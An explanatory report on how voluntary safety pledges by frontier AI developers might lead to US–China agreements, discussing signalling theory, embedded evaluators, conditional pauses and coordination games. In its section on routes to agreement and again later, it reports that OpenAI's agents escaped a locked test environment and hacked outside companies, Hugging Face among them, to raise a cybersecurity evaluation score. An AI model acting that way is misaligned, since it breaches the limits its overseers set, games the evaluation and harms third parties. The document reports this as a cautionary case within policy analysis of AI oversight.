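# Private pledges by AI developers as precursors to intergovernmental agreements

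## What a private pledge is and how it could lead to an agreement between governments

A private pledge is a public promise that a company makes about its own conduct although no law requires it. In AI, the most consequential pledges come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, such companies have promised to test their models before release, report on the risks and rule out certain uses. In 2026, their promises also covered the pace of development. Supporters hope that governments will later agree with one another on the same things. This is plausible but hard to check, because governments have many reasons to make agreements and because a company may also promise restraint to avoid binding rules.

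### Kinds of pledge

A unilateral pledge comes from one company and does not depend on others doing the same, but a company that restricts itself alone can lose its place to a rival. Anthropic, for instance, refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, while OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had turned down.

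In a joint pledge, several parties commit themselves together. The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" comes close. Its signatories, some of them senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not commit their employers to slowing down.

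A conditional pledge takes effect when a stated condition is met, usually that rivals do the same. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or temporarily halt its work if its closest competitors verifiably did the same. Systems for checking compliance would have to exist first, and the competitors would have to slow or stop. Even then, the word "expect" makes the statement a forecast of Anthropic's behaviour rather than a commitment.

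A government can also convene, draft or announce a pledge without making it law, as the White House did in 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists the signatories, which include Amazon, OpenAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu.ai. Government-brokered pledges are weak evidence that companies lead and states follow, because a government was already involved.

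### What governments can agree to

An intergovernmental agreement can be anything from a treaty to an arrangement for a telephone line between governments, and how much a pledge has achieved depends greatly on which kind it leads to. A treaty creates duties in international law. A state that ratifies one often has to change its domestic law so that companies on its territory comply, and it can leave only on the terms the treaty sets.

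A political declaration creates no legal duty. Leaders state what they intend, and a leader who goes back on it risks only their reputation. In Lima in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the US–China talks of autumn 2026, described this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

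Bilateral channels are the least demanding form of agreement, since the two governments undertake only to talk or to keep a line open for emergencies. In September 2026, the White House and the Chinese State Council both announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or requires anyone to report one. As of mid-November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

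Channels also depend heavily on the people who run them. The first official US–China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* called this a mismatch. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) rated the results as modest. The Asia Society noted that the channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

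### What a demanding agreement would contain

All of this falls far short of a treaty that would restrain AI development. One detailed design for such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence could end human life. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the US and China. The coalition would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers know how to do so safely.

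Scher and colleagues' full draft text (2025) would limit training, the computation that sets a model's internal parameters, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. States would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three times the proposed ceiling.

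A limit on hardware backs up the limit on training. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s (Nvidia AI chips) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. They take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore run small experiments but could not complete a forbidden training run in a useful time.

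Better algorithms would invalidate this calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach now would take 10²² in a little over four years. This is why the draft includes its most contentious element, a ban on research that advances frontier AI.

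For verification, states would have 120 days to locate their clusters, gather them in declared facilities and file a register, which they would update at least every 90 days. Inspectors on site could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun declared computations to see whether the results match. A state would also have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal call for a challenge inspection. But such a call needs consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by having both countries run their own intelligence and verification efforts alongside the common ones.

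Enforcement would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, states could sabotage computer systems, seize chips or attack data centres. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, before going, hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

A frontier developer could cap its own training runs, disclose where its chips are, admit outside inspectors and let them rerun its computations. But it has no power over its competitors, least of all foreign ones. It also cannot open a country's territory to another state's inspectors, search for hidden clusters, control chip exports, grant asylum to whistleblowers or impose sanctions. Only a state can do these things, and it often needs to pass a law first. Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 so that American companies would comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention,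 and it amended the Clean Air Act after ratifying the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary submission of chips for a related reason: some owners would refuse, and the US and Chinese governments would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. No participant can credibly adjudicate its own case. Anthropic also considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. Scher and colleagues are more confident about detection, since data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s show up in satellite images and power use. The two positions are compatible, because a satellite can locate a data centre, but establishing what its chips are computing requires a person or device inside.

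Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They instead outline a gradual path on which states take every step. It begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, moves to secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and then to verified limits and the full agreement. The draft's only immediate request to AI companies is that they share non-public information with key officials.

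### Four routes from pledge to agreement

The first way a pledge could help diplomacy is by giving governments information. Governments can hardly negotiate limits on a technology they cannot describe. A developer that tests its models and discloses the results shows officials what the models can do, which tests work and what precautions cost. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. Disclosures like this one give two governments a specific event to discuss on an incident line. A pledge helps in this way only if it gives officials facts they would not otherwise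 have had.

A pledge could also reassure rivals. If Beijing believes that American developers would stop when others do, it has less reason to suspect that a proposed limit is a trap, and the same holds in reverse. The difficulty is getting rivals to believe the pledge. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before its June publication. Even a sincere company speaks only for itself, and its government and competitors may hold other views.

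The third route is through domestic politics. A government that negotiates abroad also has to satisfy its legislature, voters and industries, and its win-set is the range of deals they would accept. Companies that expect to lose from a limit lobby against it, but those that already observe it have less to lose and may well want the law to bind everybody else. At the White House in September 2026, Trump agreed with Xi on the alert system for AI incidents but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That objection is weaker when the developers of the leading models ask for restraint themselves.

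Lastly, companies can supply text for the definitions, thresholds and procedures that negotiators need and rarely write from scratch. Before the September talks between the US and China, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Developers' safety policies already contain working answers to such questions. Officials can copy a company's definition, though, without caring whether the company keeps its promise.

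The routes can conflict. A pledge vague enough for every large developer to sign may widen the win-set (the range of agreements that could win domestic approval) but be useless as treaty language. Making the pledge stricter improves the language but reduces the number of developers who sign.

### Why coming first is not enough

If a company promises restraint in June and two governments agree on something similar in September, the promise may have influenced the governments, or the same event may have prompted both the promise and the agreement. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that in May 2026 officials attributed renewed American interest in an emergency channel with China to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model. A frightening model can lead developers to make promises and presidents to open talks without either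 group influencing the other. A company may also make its promise because it expects negotiations and wants to shape them or look good when they begin.

Three tests help to tell these cases apart. The first is whether governments had already planned the step. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Anthropic published its conditional pledge in June, so the pledge cannot explain the decision to talk, though it might still have affected what the two sides talked about.

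The next test is whether the agreement's content resembles the pledge's. Shared general statements that AI should be safe are weak evidence that the pledge influenced the agreement, because anybody could have written them. An unusual threshold, procedure or phrase that appears in both documents is much stronger evidence. If a developer promises to pause training and governments later agree to set up a hotline, the two are a poor match.

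The remaining test is whether the pledge is credited by officials or in records. Good sources include negotiating papers, legislative histories and statements officials made before they knew the outcome. Later remarks are less reliable, because a minister may want to flatter an industry or keep the credit. A lack of credit is also hard to interpret, because the routes from pledge to agreement leave different evidence. Borrowed text can be compared directly, and changes in lobbying positions show up in hearings and votes. But if a pledge reassured a rival government, the evidence may be in an archive that stays closed for decades.

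No single test is enough to judge a case. A pledge can fail the first test and pass the second, for example when negotiators who had long planned to meet adopt a company's wording. In that case, the company changed what the agreement contains, but the governments would have made an agreement anyway.

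## How a pledge signals something governments can believe

A pledge can inform a government or reassure a rival only if officials have some reason to believe it. A company can announce that it takes a danger seriously even if it does not. Economists and political scientists study this problem as signalling, and their work explains why only some acts by AI developers should change a government's mind.

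### When a signal is believable

In signalling theory, a sender knows something that a receiver wants to know. Here the sender is a frontier developer and the receiver is a government. The developer has a better idea than officials do of how its models behave and whether it will keep a promise once doing so becomes expensive. Officials can only infer these things from what the developer says and does.

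In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence worked out when such an inference succeeds. In his simplest example, employers cannot see how productive an applicant is but can see how much schooling the applicant has. Less able workers produce goods worth 1, and more able workers produce goods worth 2. Schooling does not make anyone more productive, but each unit costs a less able worker 1 and a more able worker, who finds study easier, only ½. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose schooling reaches a certain standard and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the standard is worth 1. If the standard is 1.5 units, reaching it would cost a less able worker 1.5, which is more than the gain, but costs a more able worker only 0.75, so only the more able workers reach it. Any standard between 1 and 2 separates the two groups in this way. If the standard is below 1, everyone reaches it, and if it is above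 2, no one does.

Officials who think a developer is sincere about its pledge may reward it with contracts, lighter rules or a say in drafting. An act separates sincere companies from insincere ones if the reward outweighs the burden of the act for the sincere but not for the insincere. An act that is equally expensive for everyone may fail this test. If a pause costs every company a billion dollars, and all of them value the reward equally, either all of them will pause or none will.

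A credible pledge must therefore demand more of an insincere company than of a sincere one, and in AI it sometimes does. A company that fears its next training run will get out of control gives up less by postponing it than a company that privately thinks the danger is hype, because the first company expects trouble from the run anyway. Similarly, an outside inspector is a nuisance to a company that has described its models honestly but a serious threat to one that has not. A bare statement is equally easy for both kinds of company to make, so it doesn't help governments tell them apart.

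### How far an act should change a government's opinion

Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that a company sincerely sees a danger. The company then makes a statement that 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would make. Out of 100 such companies, 36 of the 40 sincere ones and 48 of the 60 insincere ones would make the statement. Of those 84 companies, about 43% are sincere, so the statement should barely raise the officials' estimate from 40%.

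Suppose the company does something costly that 60% of sincere companies and 10% of insincere ones would do. That gives 24 sincere companies and 6 insincere ones, so the government's belief that the company is sincere rises to 80%. Fewer sincere companies do this than make the statement, but it is far more informative because few insincere companies do it. These percentages are invented, but the method (Bayes' rule) is general. The updated belief depends only on the starting belief and the ratio between the two percentages.

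| What the company does | Sincere companies that would do it | Insincere companies that would do it | Belief if it does | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a statement | 90% | 80% | 43% | 25% |
| Performs a costly act | 60% | 10% | 80% | 23% |
| Performs the same act once imitation is cheap | 60% | 50% | 44% | 35% |

In the last row, insincere companies have found an easy way to imitate the act. They might admit inspectors, for example, but decide what the inspectors may see. If officials cannot tell the imitation from the real act, the act is little better than a statement as evidence of sincerity.

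### Sinking costs and tying hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal that leaders can use to convince other states that they will fight. They can sink costs by mobilising troops, because the money is gone whatever happens next. They can also tie their own hands by making a public threat, because voters will punish them if they back down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

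A developer that abandons a training run loses the money it has spent on it. This is evidence of what the company believed at the time, but the company is free to race again the following month. A promise with a penalty for breaking it constrains what the company does later, which makes it more useful to governments that want restraint to last for years. The penalty is credible only if somebody will notice a breach and enforce it, and developers have withdrawn promises before.

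### What the acts of 2026 cost

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival developers endorsed pacing within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay at 10 a.m. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m.

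These endorsements were public but required very little of the people who made them. Midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on others' terms. An insincere chief executive would have had the same reason to endorse. Officials also should not treat the four endorsements as independent signals. Using the table's percentages for a statement, four independent endorsements would raise belief from 40% to about 52%, but three of these were responses to the first. Musk's was perhaps the most informative, because he had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown.

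OpenAI gave up more by pausing. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, from Axios, reports that the company paused parts of its frontier development after the agent escape it disclosed in July, whose targets included the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The lost time is a sunk cost. But an insincere company would probably have stopped as well, if only to find the fault and limit its legal exposure. The pause was also hard to see from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, as the AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. OpenAI's announcements in early September would not have led a rival to guess that it had slowed down. It released GPT-6 Astra, then revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the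 Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

The delayed share offering was much easier to observe, because anyone can check whether a company has listed its shares. Altman said in an interview released on 12 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. A company that waits at least postpones raising a great deal of money. But companies delay offerings for many reasons, such as weak demand, and Altman had an incentive to give one that reflected well on OpenAI. Listed companies also have to disclose more and answer to shareholders who can sue over misleading statements. By staying private, OpenAI may have escaped some pressure to grow, but it also avoided scrutiny that would have constrained it.

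Some of the best evidence of what developers believe came from their employees. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon gave up a job, and neither statement flattered the company. Their statements make it easier to believe that people inside these companies see a danger, but harder to believe that the companies will restrain themselves.

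### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a company. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) makes such evaluators the first step of a three-step plan and calls them the key to verifying any pacing commitment. It also commits Anthropic to admitting them whatever its rivals do. The case for letting them in early is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluation group and stands to gain from the practice, but its argument is still valid.

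Letting outside evaluators check its pledge costs a developer little money but constrains it, because evaluators who see a broken promise can report it. The constraint is stronger when they are allowed to see and publish more.

In September, Anthropic pledged to let evaluators publish without its editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). The terms it announced in October were somewhat narrower. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, can use Anthropic's internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls within those categories, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

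METR had already been working inside Anthropic for a month when Amodei made the pledge. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, dates the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to interview about fifteen Anthropic employees and review internal data. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free access to its models.

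The results were awkward for Anthropic. In August it had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it conceded that the true figure might well exceed two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* by the consultant Brinsa (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company in full control of its evaluator would hardly have let these findings become public, so the arrangement is a more credible signal than a promise alone.

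According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and explain which conclusions depended on the missing material. It had reported much less redaction after a pilot at four companies early in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Evaluators with deeper access see more confidential material, so readers have to take more of their findings on trust.

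Altman had also promised employee-like access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The terms compare with Anthropic's as follows.

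| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people, on a continuing basis | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, at a level similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; researchers who can give context | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, at least one of them internal; selected evaluations |
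| Publication | METR publishes and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; information from staff conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | One report under Transluce's editorial control; no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in set categories and judges what they cover | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

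The rule on staff conversations may prove the most restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo about an undocumented problem, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it, although Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

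Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its published results leave out much of the stage at which the Hugging Face attack arose. Its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the terms do not mention any government.

Under the other two agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, setting its own priorities within that run, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compared Goodfire's work to contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives governments little reason to believe OpenAI. Overall, Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI deserved credit for acting voluntarily and had plausibly kept the promise it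 made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but had not kept Altman's promise. The accord asks companies only to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

On paper, Anthropic's pledge is the stronger signal. It gives wider access with no announced end, and METR has already published findings that were uncomfortable for the company. OpenAI's agreements could produce equally uncomfortable reports, but these may take longer to appear because the principles OpenAI issued in September allow time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

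Both companies can end these arrangements when they like. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In Gyges's view, a financial auditor would have to step aside for less. METR's reports are not worthless, given what they revealed, but Gyges is right that nothing obliges Anthropic to let METR write another.

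Anthropic has proposed legal rules that would partly address this objection. Developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, according to The Decoder. OpenAI currently chooses its assessors and approves the individual Transluce staff who come in.

Cotra raised a different problem, which making evaluators independent would not solve. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims about risk that are precise enough to test. It is therefore much harder for an evaluator to establish that a model is safe than to establish that a company ran the tests it promised or slowed a training run. Governments would be wrong to conclude from a favourable report that the model is safe.

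### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture originally meant that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In the AI debate, critics often use the term for large companies that ask for regulation to burden smaller competitors. A company with that plan would warn about danger whether or not it believed the danger was real. If the charge is true, developers' warnings are even less informative than the worked example assumed.

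On the night of the four endorsements, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". In effect, Sacks was asking for a costly signal, and a company would have sent one by publicly slowing down alone for a long time.

A company's refusal to slow down alone is much weaker evidence than a decision to do so, because a sincere company may also refuse if it expects a less careful rival to take the lead. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that a company is sincere, and that 15% of sincere companies and 5% of insincere ones would slow down alone. Slowing down would raise the government's estimate to 67%, while refusing would lower it only to 37%. Sacks was therefore wrong to say that a refusal would settle whether a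 company is sincere.

Amodei had partly anticipated the charge in his essay. He wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when this brought accusations of regulatory capture, and that it was admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone. He also argued that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support. Both companies could also point to the training they had already slowed, although they had slowed it in response to safety incidents and to an extent that outsiders could not measure.

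The rules a company asks for are better evidence than guesses about its motives. Anthropic's proposal would require developers whose models could pose catastrophic risks to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. These duties would apply to Anthropic itself and exempt most small companies, which is hard to reconcile with the usual story of regulatory capture. They could still be a greater burden for a newcomer that has just reached the frontier than for a company with Anthropic's revenue.

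Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, made an almost opposite accusation. Axios reported that he cited OpenAI's attempts to weaken or block compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company that wanted rules to hurt its rivals would presumably have supported such audits. Lobbying costs money and attracts less attention than a chief executive's post, so it is a good guide to what a company wants. OpenAI answers that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Officials could test this by asking whether OpenAI would support a law that made its own promises compulsory. Amodei has already called on governments to require other frontier developers to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

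### Why a foreign government needs different evidence

American officials mainly want to know whether the danger is real and whether the companies are being honest about it, and they have ways to find out. On 15 September, a House committee met with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of AI. A heavily redacted report gives officials a reason to ask for the rest, and Congress can subpoena documents or pass a law requiring access.

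Chinese officials cannot do any of this. A company speaks only for itself, so they also have to judge whether the US government would allow the restraint to continue and whether other American developers would overtake the one that slowed down. The US government's signals were discouraging. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not. Even if Anthropic is sincere, Beijing also has to plan for Bessent's policy.

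Redaction makes a pledge especially hard for Chinese officials to believe. Anthropic withheld METR's evidence to avoid helping other AI developers, including Chinese ones. The facts that would best convince Beijing that a company had slowed down, such as how much computing power it uses and for what, are those the company most wants to keep from Chinese competitors. METR's staff may see these facts, but Chinese officials have little reason to take the word of an American organisation working on terms set with an American company.

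A statement that reassures one government can alarm another. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. This answers American critics who fear losing the race, but it also implies to Beijing that American restraint will last only while America is ahead.

A foreign government therefore has good reason to prefer evidence it can collect itself, such as model releases, share listings and satellite images of data centres, because this evidence does not depend on the company's word. Acts of the American state would be more convincing still. If Congress made embedded evaluators compulsory, the law would bind every American developer, and repealing it would take another public vote. The Chinese government would still have to believe that American voters or legislators would punish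 a breach, which it might doubt if the breach put the United States further ahead. American officials would have the same difficulty trusting a pledge from a Chinese developer, because they could not question its staff or demand its records.

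## Pledges that depend on what rivals do

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this would achieve much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change which company was ahead. A conditional pledge can avoid this problem if outsiders can tell whether rivals have met the condition. Competitors who agree to slow down together also risk breaking laws against collusion.

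### What a conditional pledge has to settle

A complete conditional pledge specifies six things: what event triggers the restraint (such as a model failing a safety test), who must join, what proof they must give, how long the restraint lasts, when a member may leave, and who judges disputes. The trigger need not involve competitors. In the 1970s, DuPont promised to stop making chlorofluorocarbons if scientific evidence showed that these gases did harm.

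The parts of such a pledge affect one another. A developer a year behind probably cannot take the lead during a three-month pause but might during a two-year one, so a longer pause needs more members. The exit rule also serves as the penalty for cheating, because a company's only possible response to a rival that breaks the deal is often to start racing again.

Anthropic made any slowdown of its own depend on what other developers "at or near the frontier" did. It added that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. This roughly indicates who must join, although Anthropic named no developers and did not define "near". It also set a high standard of proof, under which developers would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped and that nobody was using the pause to secretly get ahead. Anthropic did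 not say what evidence would be enough.

Anthropic left most of the other parts unspecified. It proposed no trigger, no condition for lifting a pause and no adjudicator. Reuters (2026) summarised the idea as a slowdown if AI systems begin improving themselves faster than society can manage the risks. That describes the worry adequately but is too vague to set a date for stopping. Anthropic also did not say what it would do if another company cheated during a pause.

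Anthropic could not have settled all the terms alone, because its rivals would have to accept them. It promised to discuss the open questions with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and to publish the results. But it could have stated its own conditions, such as which companies it was waiting for and what evidence it would accept. Rivals could then have met those conditions and seen whether Anthropic kept its word. Without them, Anthropic would find the pledge hard to break, so keeping it would be only weak evidence that Anthropic honors its commitments.

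Even precise conditional promises may never take effect. If two developers each promise to slow down once the other does, both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their promises. They need a common starting signal, such as a date or a test result, or one of them has to slow down first.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already proposed a scheme with such a signal in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes how it would work. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers are notified and stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the dangerous capability has been investigated and brought under control and the models meet defined safety thresholds.

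In the loosest version of the scheme, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure pushes it to do so. In a stricter version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. In a still stricter version, the developers sign an agreement with one another.

| Part of the pledge | Anthropic's June 2026 statement | Coordinated pausing, as Felstead describes it |
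|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Left open | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities |
| Who must join | Developers at or near the frontier, in several countries | Developers working on similar models |
| Proof | Must be verifiable; method left open | Test results; in one version, from a shared auditor |
| Duration | "Temporarily"; condition for lifting left open | Until models meet defined safety thresholds |
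| Exit | Left open | Depends on the version; free under the voluntary one |
| Judge | Left open | Each developer, or the shared auditor |

Coordinated pausing is less demanding for developers than a general halt, because they stop only work on models like the one that failed. But a developer that expects a failure to stop its work has a reason to test late or choose tests that its model will pass. The shared auditor is the best safeguard against this, provided that it chooses the tests and sees the models early enough. Coordinated pausing also works better for some dangers than others. An auditor can give a model a hacking task and watch the result, but has no comparable test for whether the model would try to escape human control.

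### When trust is enough

Whether a developer would keep a conditional pledge depends largely on how much it would gain by cheating, as two simple games illustrate. In each game, two developers choose whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented and represent how much a developer values each outcome.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
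|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 in the assurance game, 5 in the prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

Both developers prefer mutual restraint (4 each) to a race (2 each), and each does worst if it holds back while the other races. The games differ only in what a developer gets by racing alone.

In the assurance game, a developer that races alone gets 3, less than the 4 it would get if both held back. Neither developer wants to race if the other holds back, but each may still race for fear that the other will. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is greater than two-thirds. At 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the developer races. At 75%, restraint is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so it holds back.

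Whether a rival holds back can depend heavily on how credible a company's signals are. In the earlier worked example, officials initially thought there was a 40% chance that a company was sincere. A statement that was easy to make raised their estimate to 43%, while an act that required a real sacrifice raised it to 80%. If a rival started with the same estimate, and sincere companies did restrain themselves, the rival would keep racing after the statement but hold back after the sacrifice.

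The standard becomes much harder to meet with more companies. Suppose that a single holdout would ruin the deal, and a developer thinks each of its rivals is 90% likely to restrain itself, independently of the others. With three rivals, the chance that all of them do is about 73%, which meets the standard. A fourth rival lowers it to just under 66%, which does not, so the developer should race.

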